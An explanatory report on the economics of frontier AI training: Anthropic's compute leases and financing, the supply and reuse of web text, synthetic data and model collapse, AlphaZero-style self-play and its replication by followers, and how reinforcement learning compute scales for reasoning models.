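A university group can rent 128 H100s for a few weeks because the cloud provider has thousands more and will easily find another customer afterwards. No provider keeps a gigawatt of computing capacity free for short rentals, because it would have to spend $38 billion before collecting any rent. Before building, it therefore wants a tenant to commit to paying enough rent, for long enough, to cover the cost of the site.

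According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies build the sites, and they can borrow the money because Anthropic has promised to pay. In one such contract, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 GW from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

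Large amounts of compute are sometimes available at short notice, but at a higher price. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. This spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. A follower that decides late to train a large model faces the same premium and probably has less money to pay it.

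Long contracts are cheaper but riskier, because a developer has to sign them before it knows how many customers it will have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company would lose customers to competitors if it bought too little capacity and could be unable to pay if it bought too much. He said Anthropic plans around a slow-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

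### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic had to disclose its obligations in a securities filing before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The 10 November version lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

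Many news reports give much lower totals. The first version of the filing, from 26 October, left the total blank, so readers added up its parts in different ways. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) combined $417 billion of contracts with $125 billion to $150 billion for later capacity, and mentioned $125.2 billion of lease payments separately. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counted seven deals worth $630 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) arrived at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic filled in the total on 2 November, at $895.4 billion, and raised it slightly a week later.

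Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion was non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay that share whether or not it uses the capacity. Its customers have made no similar commitment and can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

Anthropic's suppliers are also a risk. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell it compute, own part of it and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first. It has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 from SpaceX, the parent of a rival developer.

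### How users pay for training

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, whereas the cost of answering requests rises with use. A developer with many paying users can therefore cover its training costs from the revenue left after the cost of serving them.

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Those customers paid $16.3 billion. Serving them took under $3 billion of compute, which left more than $13 billion for research, staff and other costs.

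The ratio of revenue to compute spending can change quickly. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, its revenue growth slowed to 47%, bringing revenue to $17.0 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its compute bill grew faster, to nearly $10 billion (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*), so revenue fell to about $1.70 per dollar of compute.

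Smaller developers have much less revenue to draw on. Epoch AI compared company accounts for 2025, using press reports for Anthropic and share-listing documents for the other two:

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, January to September | Z.ai, January to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
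| Compute for serving users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Research compute per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $2.68 | $6.78 |

Research compute was the largest expense at all three companies. Anthropic's revenue would have covered it, while Z.ai's would have covered only about a seventh of it. In a later comparison, Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. A company trying to catch up with so little revenue needs investors who will accept years of losses, or a parent company with a profitable business outside AI, such as Meituan's food delivery.

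### Whether financing limits growth

Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, and OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. Because chips also deliver roughly 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year, the amount of compute they buy grows by a factor of about four to five and a half annually. This is in line with the fivefold annual growth of frontier training runs, so the trend depends on spending continuing to triple or quadruple every year.

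So far, lenders have been willing to provide it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. It works as follows:

1. Anthropic agrees to lease the TPU systems for five years.
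2. A company created for the deal borrows from investors, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom can take over the lease or have the systems sold. It then covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Broadcom takes on this risk because it profits from selling more TPU systems. Its support lowers the interest rate on the debt. The largest protected part, $24 billion, was borrowed at 5.75%, compared with 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost an extra $660 million a year. The guarantee accounts for only part of that difference, because the protected lenders also get their money back first.

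The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, and Google partly guarantees the rent. In total, Anthropic's suppliers borrowed roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, not far from the $38 billion in Epoch AI's model.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier compute in the near term. Later events support this for Anthropic. Its November share sale, the largest on record, raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). It already held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments and owed $6.2 billion in debt on its own books. If its commitments for 2028 to 2030 fall due evenly, that cash could cover about two years of them without any revenue.

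Spending can't keep growing at this pace for long, though. Two more years of fourfold annual growth would take Anthropic's compute spending from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion, while capital spending on AI across the whole industry is now approaching $1 trillion a year. Anthropic has signed commitments for about $117 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030, so it would need many more contracts to sustain the trend. The large cloud companies that build much of the capacity are also running short of cash. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

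A lack of financing will probably stop most followers long before it stops the leaders. Anthropic could borrow against future revenue because its sales were growing extraordinarily fast and Google and Broadcom backed much of the debt. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year by August 2026, three times as much as a year earlier, so its lenders have similar grounds for confidence. Z.ai, with revenue of $27 million in half a year, could not sign a credible lease for a $38 billion site unless a government or a much larger company guaranteed the payments.

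## Where the training data comes from as runs grow

Larger training runs need more text, which developers can't simply buy as they buy chips, because people write it far more slowly than companies add computing power. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold each year.

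### How much text a run needs

At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives

tokens = √(training compute / 0.3)

GPT-3's compute budget therefore calls for about 1 trillion tokens, more than three times what OpenAI used. The million-chip run calls for about 106 trillion. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, the amount of text needed grows 2.2-fold a year.

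Sparse models need more text. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, the "active" ones, on each token, and these determine how much compute training takes per token. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports that sparser models reach a lower loss on a fixed compute budget. The best ones have more total parameters but fewer active ones, which leaves compute for more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same shift in model size at all five budgets tested.

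*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) uses the first of these results to estimate that a model with one expert in 32 active needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Meta had measured a best ratio of about 40 tokens per parameter for the dense Llama 3.1, so the estimate for the sparser model is about 240.

| Compute budget | FLOP | Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | Sparse, 240 tokens per active parameter |
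|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion | 140 trillion |
| Million-chip run | 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 106 trillion | 370 trillion |
| Forecast for 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 820 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

A twelvefold higher ratio of tokens to active parameters raises the amount of text only 3.5-fold, because the number of active parameters shrinks. The last column extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind it, but actual sparse models use even higher ratios. Epoch AI lists 400 tokens per active parameter for DeepSeek-V3 and 484 for Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025. Developers choose such high ratios partly to make the finished model cheap to run.

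The table also assumes all the compute goes into pretraining. If half goes into reinforcement learning, the text needed falls by about 30%.

### How much text there is

The standard estimate of how much text is on the indexed web comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They started with about 250 billion pages in Google's index, 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion. Including text that search engines don't index, such as private messages, might bring the total to 3,100 trillion.

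They then judged that only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, and that developers can stretch this text up to about fivefold by using it repeatedly. These adjustments give an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

If the 510 trillion is right, the indexed web has about 50 to 200 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text. This is less than the 300 trillion that people often quote as if it were all distinct. It could be just enough for the million-chip run if the model were dense. A sparse model would have to train on the text several times, and the run forecast for 2030 would need more text than the central estimate even with repetition.

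In 2022, the same group expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. It changed its forecast after learning that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that repeating data does less harm than it had thought. The 2024 version gives a median exhaustion date of 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Elon Musk claimed in January 2025 that the data had run out in 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

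The forecast has not yet failed or come true. Villalobos and colleagues started from datasets of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, growing 2.4-fold a year, which gives 24 trillion in 2025. Nesov notes that Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, both released that year, used 36 and 40 trillion, so the largest disclosed datasets were ahead of the trend. Leading developers no longer say how much text they use. If developers train on five times more text than is compute-optimal, the forecast's median date moves to 2027.

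Running out of text would not stop progress at once. A developer could keep the text fixed and enlarge the model, which Villalobos and colleagues think could match the gains from up to 100 times more compute before improvement levels off. It could also train on images and video. Counting each image or second of video as 22 tokens, Epoch AI estimates that these would add about 400 trillion tokens, roughly as much as the text on the indexed web. It is unclear how much a model learns about language or reasoning from video.

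### Using the same text again

A pass, or epoch, is one complete use of a dataset. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much further passes over the same data improve a model. In one comparison, a model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

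They fitted the results to

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−r/15))]

where *U* is the number of distinct tokens and *r* the number of repeats after the first pass. Each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four passes are therefore worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, sixteen are worth 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than sixteen.

This formula is unreliable when compute is plentiful because it assumes that extra passes eventually stop helping but never do harm. With too many passes, real models start to memorise the text and get worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their own runs, including models trained for 44 passes.

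Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for such overfitting. In its simplest form, it is proportional to

repeats × parameters / distinct tokens

so a large model suffers more from repetition than a small one. They tested the formula with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The original Chinchilla law, which treats repeats as fresh text, pointed to a model of 700 million parameters and ten passes. The new formula pointed to 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model's loss was 0.14 lower. Muennighoff and colleagues had advised the opposite, putting most of the extra compute into more passes.

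*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026), a more recent paper, explains much of the conflict by showing that the best number of passes over the text depends on whether larger models get more distinct text. When every model got the same text, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of distinct text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed.

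They also measured when repeated tokens are worth on average half as much as fresh ones:

passes ≈ 2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

where the tokens include repeats. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is between five and six passes. At 300, it is about ten. A second pass was worth nearly as much as fresh text in every case. For a fixed stock of text, they found that a developer should enlarge the model and add passes together, until the loss stops improving at five or six passes. Beyond that point, more compute made the predicted loss worse.

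It is unclear whether these results hold at frontier scale, and the answer matters a great deal. By Chai and Xiong's formula, training on the same text four times instead of on fresh text raises loss by about 0.012 bits per byte at 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 0.03 per token. That is modest for a model the size of Chinchilla, which has a reducible loss of 0.157. With Grok 4's compute budget, the reducible loss on the corrected curve is only 0.047, so the same penalty would be two thirds as large. But the largest model behind the formula had 361 million parameters, and the penalty may well shrink in models thousands of times larger.

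Sparse models need the most text and tolerate repetition worst. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared dense and sparse models with the same number of active parameters. The small dense models could use their data about eight times before getting noticeably worse, while the sparse ones began to get worse at four. At 32 passes, the sparse models had lost their advantage and performed worse than the dense ones. The damage depended on total parameters, and sparse models have more of them. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that denser models keep more of their reasoning ability when text is limited. A developer short of text may therefore have to give up some of the compute savings that make sparse models attractive.

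### Spending compute to save text

Stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising, makes repetition less harmful. The usual method is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the standard amount cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model a developer could train with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay and trained several models separately, then averaged their predictions. They estimate that, as both the size and the number of models grow without limit, this approach would match the standard method with about a fifth of the text. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but they could train a single model on the predictions of eight and keep 83% of the benefit.

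If such methods work at larger scales, they will help whoever has compute to spare. A leader could get more out of the same web pages than a follower with only enough compute to train one model on them. But a follower with less compute also needs less text. A run with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs only a tenth as much text, so the follower can choose the best tenth.

### Choosing text and generating more

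Filtering makes each token more useful but leaves fewer of them. DCLM, an open dataset, keeps only about 4 trillion of the 240 trillion tokens in its raw pool, or less than 2%. Jha and colleagues found that one pass over the unfiltered pool gave better results than 32 passes over the filtered text. They think a milder filter with fewer repeats would probably beat both.

The best filter therefore depends on the size of the run. A developer repeating GPT-3's training needs a trillion tokens and could discard three quarters of DCLM. A developer with Grok 4's training budget would have to use text that DCLM's filter discards, or repeat the good text about ten times. Filtering can help a lot when a run is small enough to be selective. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* reports that FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, achieves the same results with about an eighth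 as many tokens. That figure comes from a blog post arguing for more spending on data, so it is probably a favourable case.

Developers can also have a model write text for pretraining, for example by rephrasing existing web pages more clearly while preserving their facts. The same post reports that BeyondWeb, a dataset built this way, made training 7.7 times faster.

Generating high-quality training text takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI considered a model trained with a tenth of the compute planned for its successor. If it reasoned step by step, using ten times as much compute per answer, it might write as well as the successor would. The successor would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, and generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Writing the successor's whole training set would therefore take 10 × 2 / 3.2, or about 6.3, FLOP per token for each of the successor's parameters.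 Training takes 6, so generating the text would roughly double the compute needed for the run. For the million-chip run, that would add $4.8 billion in rent. This calculation is rough, and Epoch AI called the whole idea speculative in 2024.

At the experimental end, Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, fed random characters through neural networks with random weights and pretrained models on the output. Models pretrained on this output, which contains patterns but no facts, learned real data faster. The experiments were small, so the method is a long way from replacing web text.

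### When model output does harm

Training on model output can degrade later models, an effect called model collapse. This happens mainly because rare content disappears from the training data. If a fact appears in one document in a million and a model writes a million documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it, even if the model reproduces the frequencies perfectly. A successor trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, and neither can later models trained only on the successor's output.

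Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the cycle. The models got worse with each generation, but much less when a tenth of the original text stayed in the training data. In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided collapse by adding each generation's output to the existing data instead of replacing that data.

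Developers have no reason to throw away their human-written text, so the severe form of collapse is unlikely in practice. They can also check machine-written answers before training on them, as they do with mathematics and code. The risk is greater in subjects where no reliable check exists and a model's mistakes look as good as its correct statements. Even there, the extra text will probably help the model less rather than ruin it.

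### What data costs

Most pretraining text costs nothing to copy from the web. Developers mainly pay for material that its owners can withhold or sue over, and to have new tasks written.

The largest known copyright settlement shows how expensive the first kind can be. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Assuming 100,000 words per book, that is $24,000 per million tokens, compared with $45 per million tokens in rent for the million-chip run. The books would supply about 0.06% of the text that run needs, so no developer could buy its whole dataset at that price.

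The settlement was compensation for piracy, however, not the price of a licence. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent. If buying and scanning a book costs $30, a follower could get the same 500,000 books for $15 million. Other courts may rule differently, and the risk is greatest for the carefully edited books and journalism that developers want most.

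Licences for news cost less than the settlement. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. OpenAI has signed deals with several publishers, including The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. A $25 million licence would add half a percent to the rent for the million-chip run, but it is more than fifty times the cost of repeating GPT-3's training run. Licences burden small developers most because the price is negotiated and doesn't depend on how much compute a developer uses.

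Reinforcement learning (RL) requires a different kind of data. An RL environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an online shop or a software project, together with tasks and a program that grades the results. Experts in fields such as law or medicine often write the tasks. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. For comparison, the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025.

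Prices for individual tasks are mostly private. At an assumed $1,000 each, 100,000 tasks would cost $100 million. A developer with more chips doesn't necessarily have to buy more tasks, since a model can attempt the same task many times. But a model learns little from a task once it reliably succeeds at it, so the leader has to keep buying harder ones, which take better-paid experts longer to write. These costs rise more with the model's ability than with the FLOP used in the run.

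### Whether latecomers pay more

Websites have become harder to copy. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that within about a year, site owners had told crawlers to stay away from 5% of the text in C4, a widely used public dataset, and 28% of the text from its most important sources. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

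An early entrant that copied those pages before the restrictions still has them. But this advantage is limited for older text, because Common Crawl has archived much of it and researchers have published cleaned versions. FineWeb alone has about 15 trillion tokens, as much as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. A follower repeating an older result can therefore download more filtered text than it needs without building a crawler.

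At the frontier, a follower is worse off. Open datasets are too small for a run with Grok 4's budget unless the run repeats data, and recent pages from the best sources increasingly require a licence. The follower also has to buy or build its own RL environments, although it may find cheaper versions of tasks that the leader paid to invent.

A rich latecomer can still train a strong model without using the outputs of other companies' models. In June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) introduced MAI-Thinking-1, which has a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Microsoft says it trained the model from scratch on "clean, enterprise-grade data", with no outputs from other companies' models. It scored 97% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and was among the strongest models of its size. Microsoft has not said what the data cost.

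## Models that produce training data and research for their successors

In some fields a model can produce its own training material faster than people can write it, provided it has a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Board games provide one, because the rules decide who has won. In 2017 DeepMind used this to train a program without any human games, and other groups later repeated the result with far less hardware.

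### How AlphaZero taught itself

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules alone, starting with random moves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built it around a neural network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. Training repeated three steps:

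1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it simulates 800 continuations, using the network to pick promising ones.
2. It records which moves this search favoured and who won.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict both from the position alone.

The search finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network can learn from it, and the improved network then guides a better search. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives Elo ratings for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. A player rated 400 Elo points higher wins about ten games in eleven. After 40 days the program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the best humans were in the low 3,000s, so the network alone had reached roughly professional strength. Progress stopped when the network could no longer get better at predicting the search.

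AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and only 64 to train its network. A network trained on chess can't play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, so AlphaZero needed a separate training run for each type of game.

### What followers needed to repeat it

DeepMind published its method but not its code or trained networks. Facebook (now Meta) had a superhuman Go program by April 2018, four months after the AlphaZero paper. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that this prototype won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. The team then trained a stronger model on about 2,000 GPUs, choosing several settings that DeepMind's papers had left out.

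Leela Zero, an open-source project with no such cluster, relied on volunteers who donated GPU time, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). Self-play suits volunteers because each computer can play games by itself and send back only the records. But the project took years, and ELF OpenGo beat its best network 980 games to 18 in a 2018 match.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, then trained KataGo to surpass ELF OpenGo's final model with far less hardware, using fewer than 30 GPUs.

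| Go program | Chips | Length of run | Total chip time | Games played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 5,064 TPUs | 34 hours | 20 TPU-years | 21 million |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,008 V100 GPUs | 16 days | 74 GPU-years to the final model | 20 million |
| KataGo | 26 to 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years | 4.2 million |

Wu puts DeepMind's main Go run at 41 TPU-years, which implies about three days on 5,000 TPUs rather than 34 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, ELF OpenGo's run would have cost about $1.3 million and KataGo's about $25,000.

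Much of the saving came from getting more information out of each game. AlphaZero's network learned only who had won, so a defeat gave it little information about what had gone wrong. KataGo's network also had to predict which player would own each point on the board at the end, which showed it the area it had misjudged. KataGo also searched deeply on only a quarter of its moves, so it finished more games with the same compute. But *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that chess may need a different balance between finishing games and searching positions.

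KataGo's later history shows how much more compute it takes to stay ahead than to repeat an old result. It passed ELF OpenGo after 513 GPU-days of training. By 2022 it was the strongest public Go program, and its latest networks had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as much, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

### Harder games need far more compute

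Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how the compute needed for self-play depends on the difficulty of the game. He trained about 200 small AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, a game with simple rules and an adjustable board size. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a 9 × 9 board takes about 2,400 times as much as a 5 × 5 board. The compute needed to beat random play at all rose by a factor of four with each increase in board size.

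In Hex, between random and perfect play, ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo points. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would win only about 5% of its games against the leader. But the leader can't improve beyond perfect play, so a follower that eventually uses the same amount of compute catches up. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling in two other small games, Connect Four and Pentago.

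Jones also found that a model can make up for less training by searching longer when it plays. A model trained with ten times more compute needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. The extra training improves every later game, so it doesn't have to be repeated for each move as search does.

### Reasoning models as a source of training data

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, brought something like this search to language models. It reasons at length before answering, and it is more accurate when it reasons for longer. In January 2025, after OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, an argument spread that the main use of such a model is to produce training data for the next one.

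When o1 solves a hard problem after many failed attempts, its developer can remove those attempts and train a successor on the solution that worked. The successor then finds such solutions quickly and can solve harder problems with long searches of its own. Longer searches with the same model soon stop helping, so at some point the developer gains more by training a better model. It may keep its best model for internal use and sell a smaller, cheaper one trained on that model's output. Outsiders would then see only some of the successive models, just as Go players never saw most of AlphaGo Zero's intermediate versions.

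Forethought's essay describes the same cycle and mentions suggestions that OpenAI trained o3 on many runs of o1, but OpenAI has disclosed too little to confirm this. The essay adds that the cycle might stall in language models because each round could take too long or the model might need many more parameters to absorb what the search had found.

For problems with checkable answers, the cycle has five steps:

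1. The model makes several attempts at each problem, commonly 16.
2. A program checks them, by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code against tests.
3. The developer keeps the problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. If all attempts score the same, there is nothing to compare.
4. Training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
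5. The updated model tries again, without the problems that it now nearly always solves.

In a simpler version, the developer keeps only the successful attempts and trains a new model to imitate them.

### Why a stronger starting model is cheaper to improve

The cycle can't begin until the model sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average for each success. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, so

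FLOP per solved problem = 2 × active parameters × tokens per attempt / *p*

| Active parameters | Tokens per attempt | FLOP per attempt | Per solution, 1 success in 10 | Per solution, 1 success in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 100 billion | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100 billion | 100,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²⁰ |

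Suppose a developer wants one correct solution to each of 100,000 problems, using a model with 100 billion active parameters and attempts of 10,000 tokens. If the model succeeds once in 10 attempts, the 128-GPU cluster needs 11 hours at 40% utilisation, at a rent of about $2,800. If it succeeds once in 10,000, the same job takes 15 months and costs $2.8 million. (Utilisation is often lower when a model generates text, which would lengthen both jobs.)

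A larger model can therefore take less compute to improve, even though each attempt takes more. If the 100-billion-parameter model succeeds once in 10 attempts and the 10-billion-parameter model once in 10,000, the larger model needs a hundredth of the compute per solution. The smaller model also wastes most of its training problems. With 16 attempts at each, it solves only about one problem in 600 at least once, while the larger model solves 81%.

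The 1,000-fold penalty applies only at the start, since the success rate rises as the model learns. A developer can also begin with easier problems or train on a stronger model's solutions.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports tests of models on puzzles whose solutions are sequences of moves. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining did better after training on worked solutions. The models were tiny, with at most 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of pretraining.

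A follower doesn't have to pay for pretraining if someone else gives away a strong model. *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, an early post on the subject, warned that developers might release open-weight models that look harmless, and others could later cheaply add reasoning training to them.

### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimated that its reinforcement learning (RL) took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of the compute for pretraining. That estimate was probably too high. DeepSeek later disclosed that the RL for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, took 100,000 GPU-hours on H800s, or 3.75% of the GPU-hours for pretraining. Even at full 16-bit speed, those chips could have done only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in that time.

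RL's share of training compute then rose quickly. OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. At Grok 4's launch in July 2025, xAI presented a chart showing about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

Epoch AI had predicted that RL compute couldn't keep growing at this pace. When RL is a small part of training, a developer can increase it tenfold and barely change the total bill. Once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as total training compute. A follower could therefore copy the first reasoning models cheaply, but matching models in which RL takes half the compute costs much more.

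### What extra RL compute buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring the returns. Most of their tests trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Its success rate on unseen problems followed an S-shaped curve:

success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here *C* is the RL compute, *R₀* the starting success rate and *A* the ceiling it approaches. *M* is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. For ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, *B* was about 2. At that value, training achieves 80% of the possible gain at twice *M*, 90% at three times *M* and 99% at ten times *M*.

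If a leader and a follower train the same model on the same problems, the leader's extra compute soon makes little difference. A follower that stops at three times *M* gets 90% of the gain, and a leader with ten times the follower's compute gets 99.9%. To stay well ahead, the leader has to raise the performance ceiling. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, longer answers, larger batches and a larger model all raised it. The larger model, Llama 4 Scout (17 billion active parameters), outperformed the small one with a sixth as much RL compute.

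Details of the method also changed the ceiling. With one earlier recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in longer ones, so a follower limited to short runs may pick the wrong method. It can reduce this risk by fitting the curve to the early part of a run. Khatri and colleagues fitted theirs to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. A cluster of 128 of the same GPUs (Nvidia GB200s) could do the whole run in 33 days.

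More recent tests suggest that such forecasts are less reliable outside mathematics. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone and on mathematics mixed with some coding problems. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and both matched the data almost perfectly. When they continued training to nearly twice the compute, the straight line predicted the mathematics-only run better, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve implied. Forecasts for coding and planning were much less accurate than those for mathematics.

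They also asked whether RL teaches a model new ways to solve problems or makes it choose better among those it already has. Their evidence points mostly to better choices. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in a set of answers fell from 3.2 to 2.7 after RL. The trained model usually did better on a single attempt, but on many tests the original solved more problems when both models had 1,024 attempts at each one. But on BoxNet, a planning task, RL raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's answers also used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original, though it might have appeared with more attempts.

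If RL mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, a follower can't make up for a weak base model by running the cycle for longer. But these were short runs on small models, so they don't show how far a frontier developer can get by alternating between RL and new base models.

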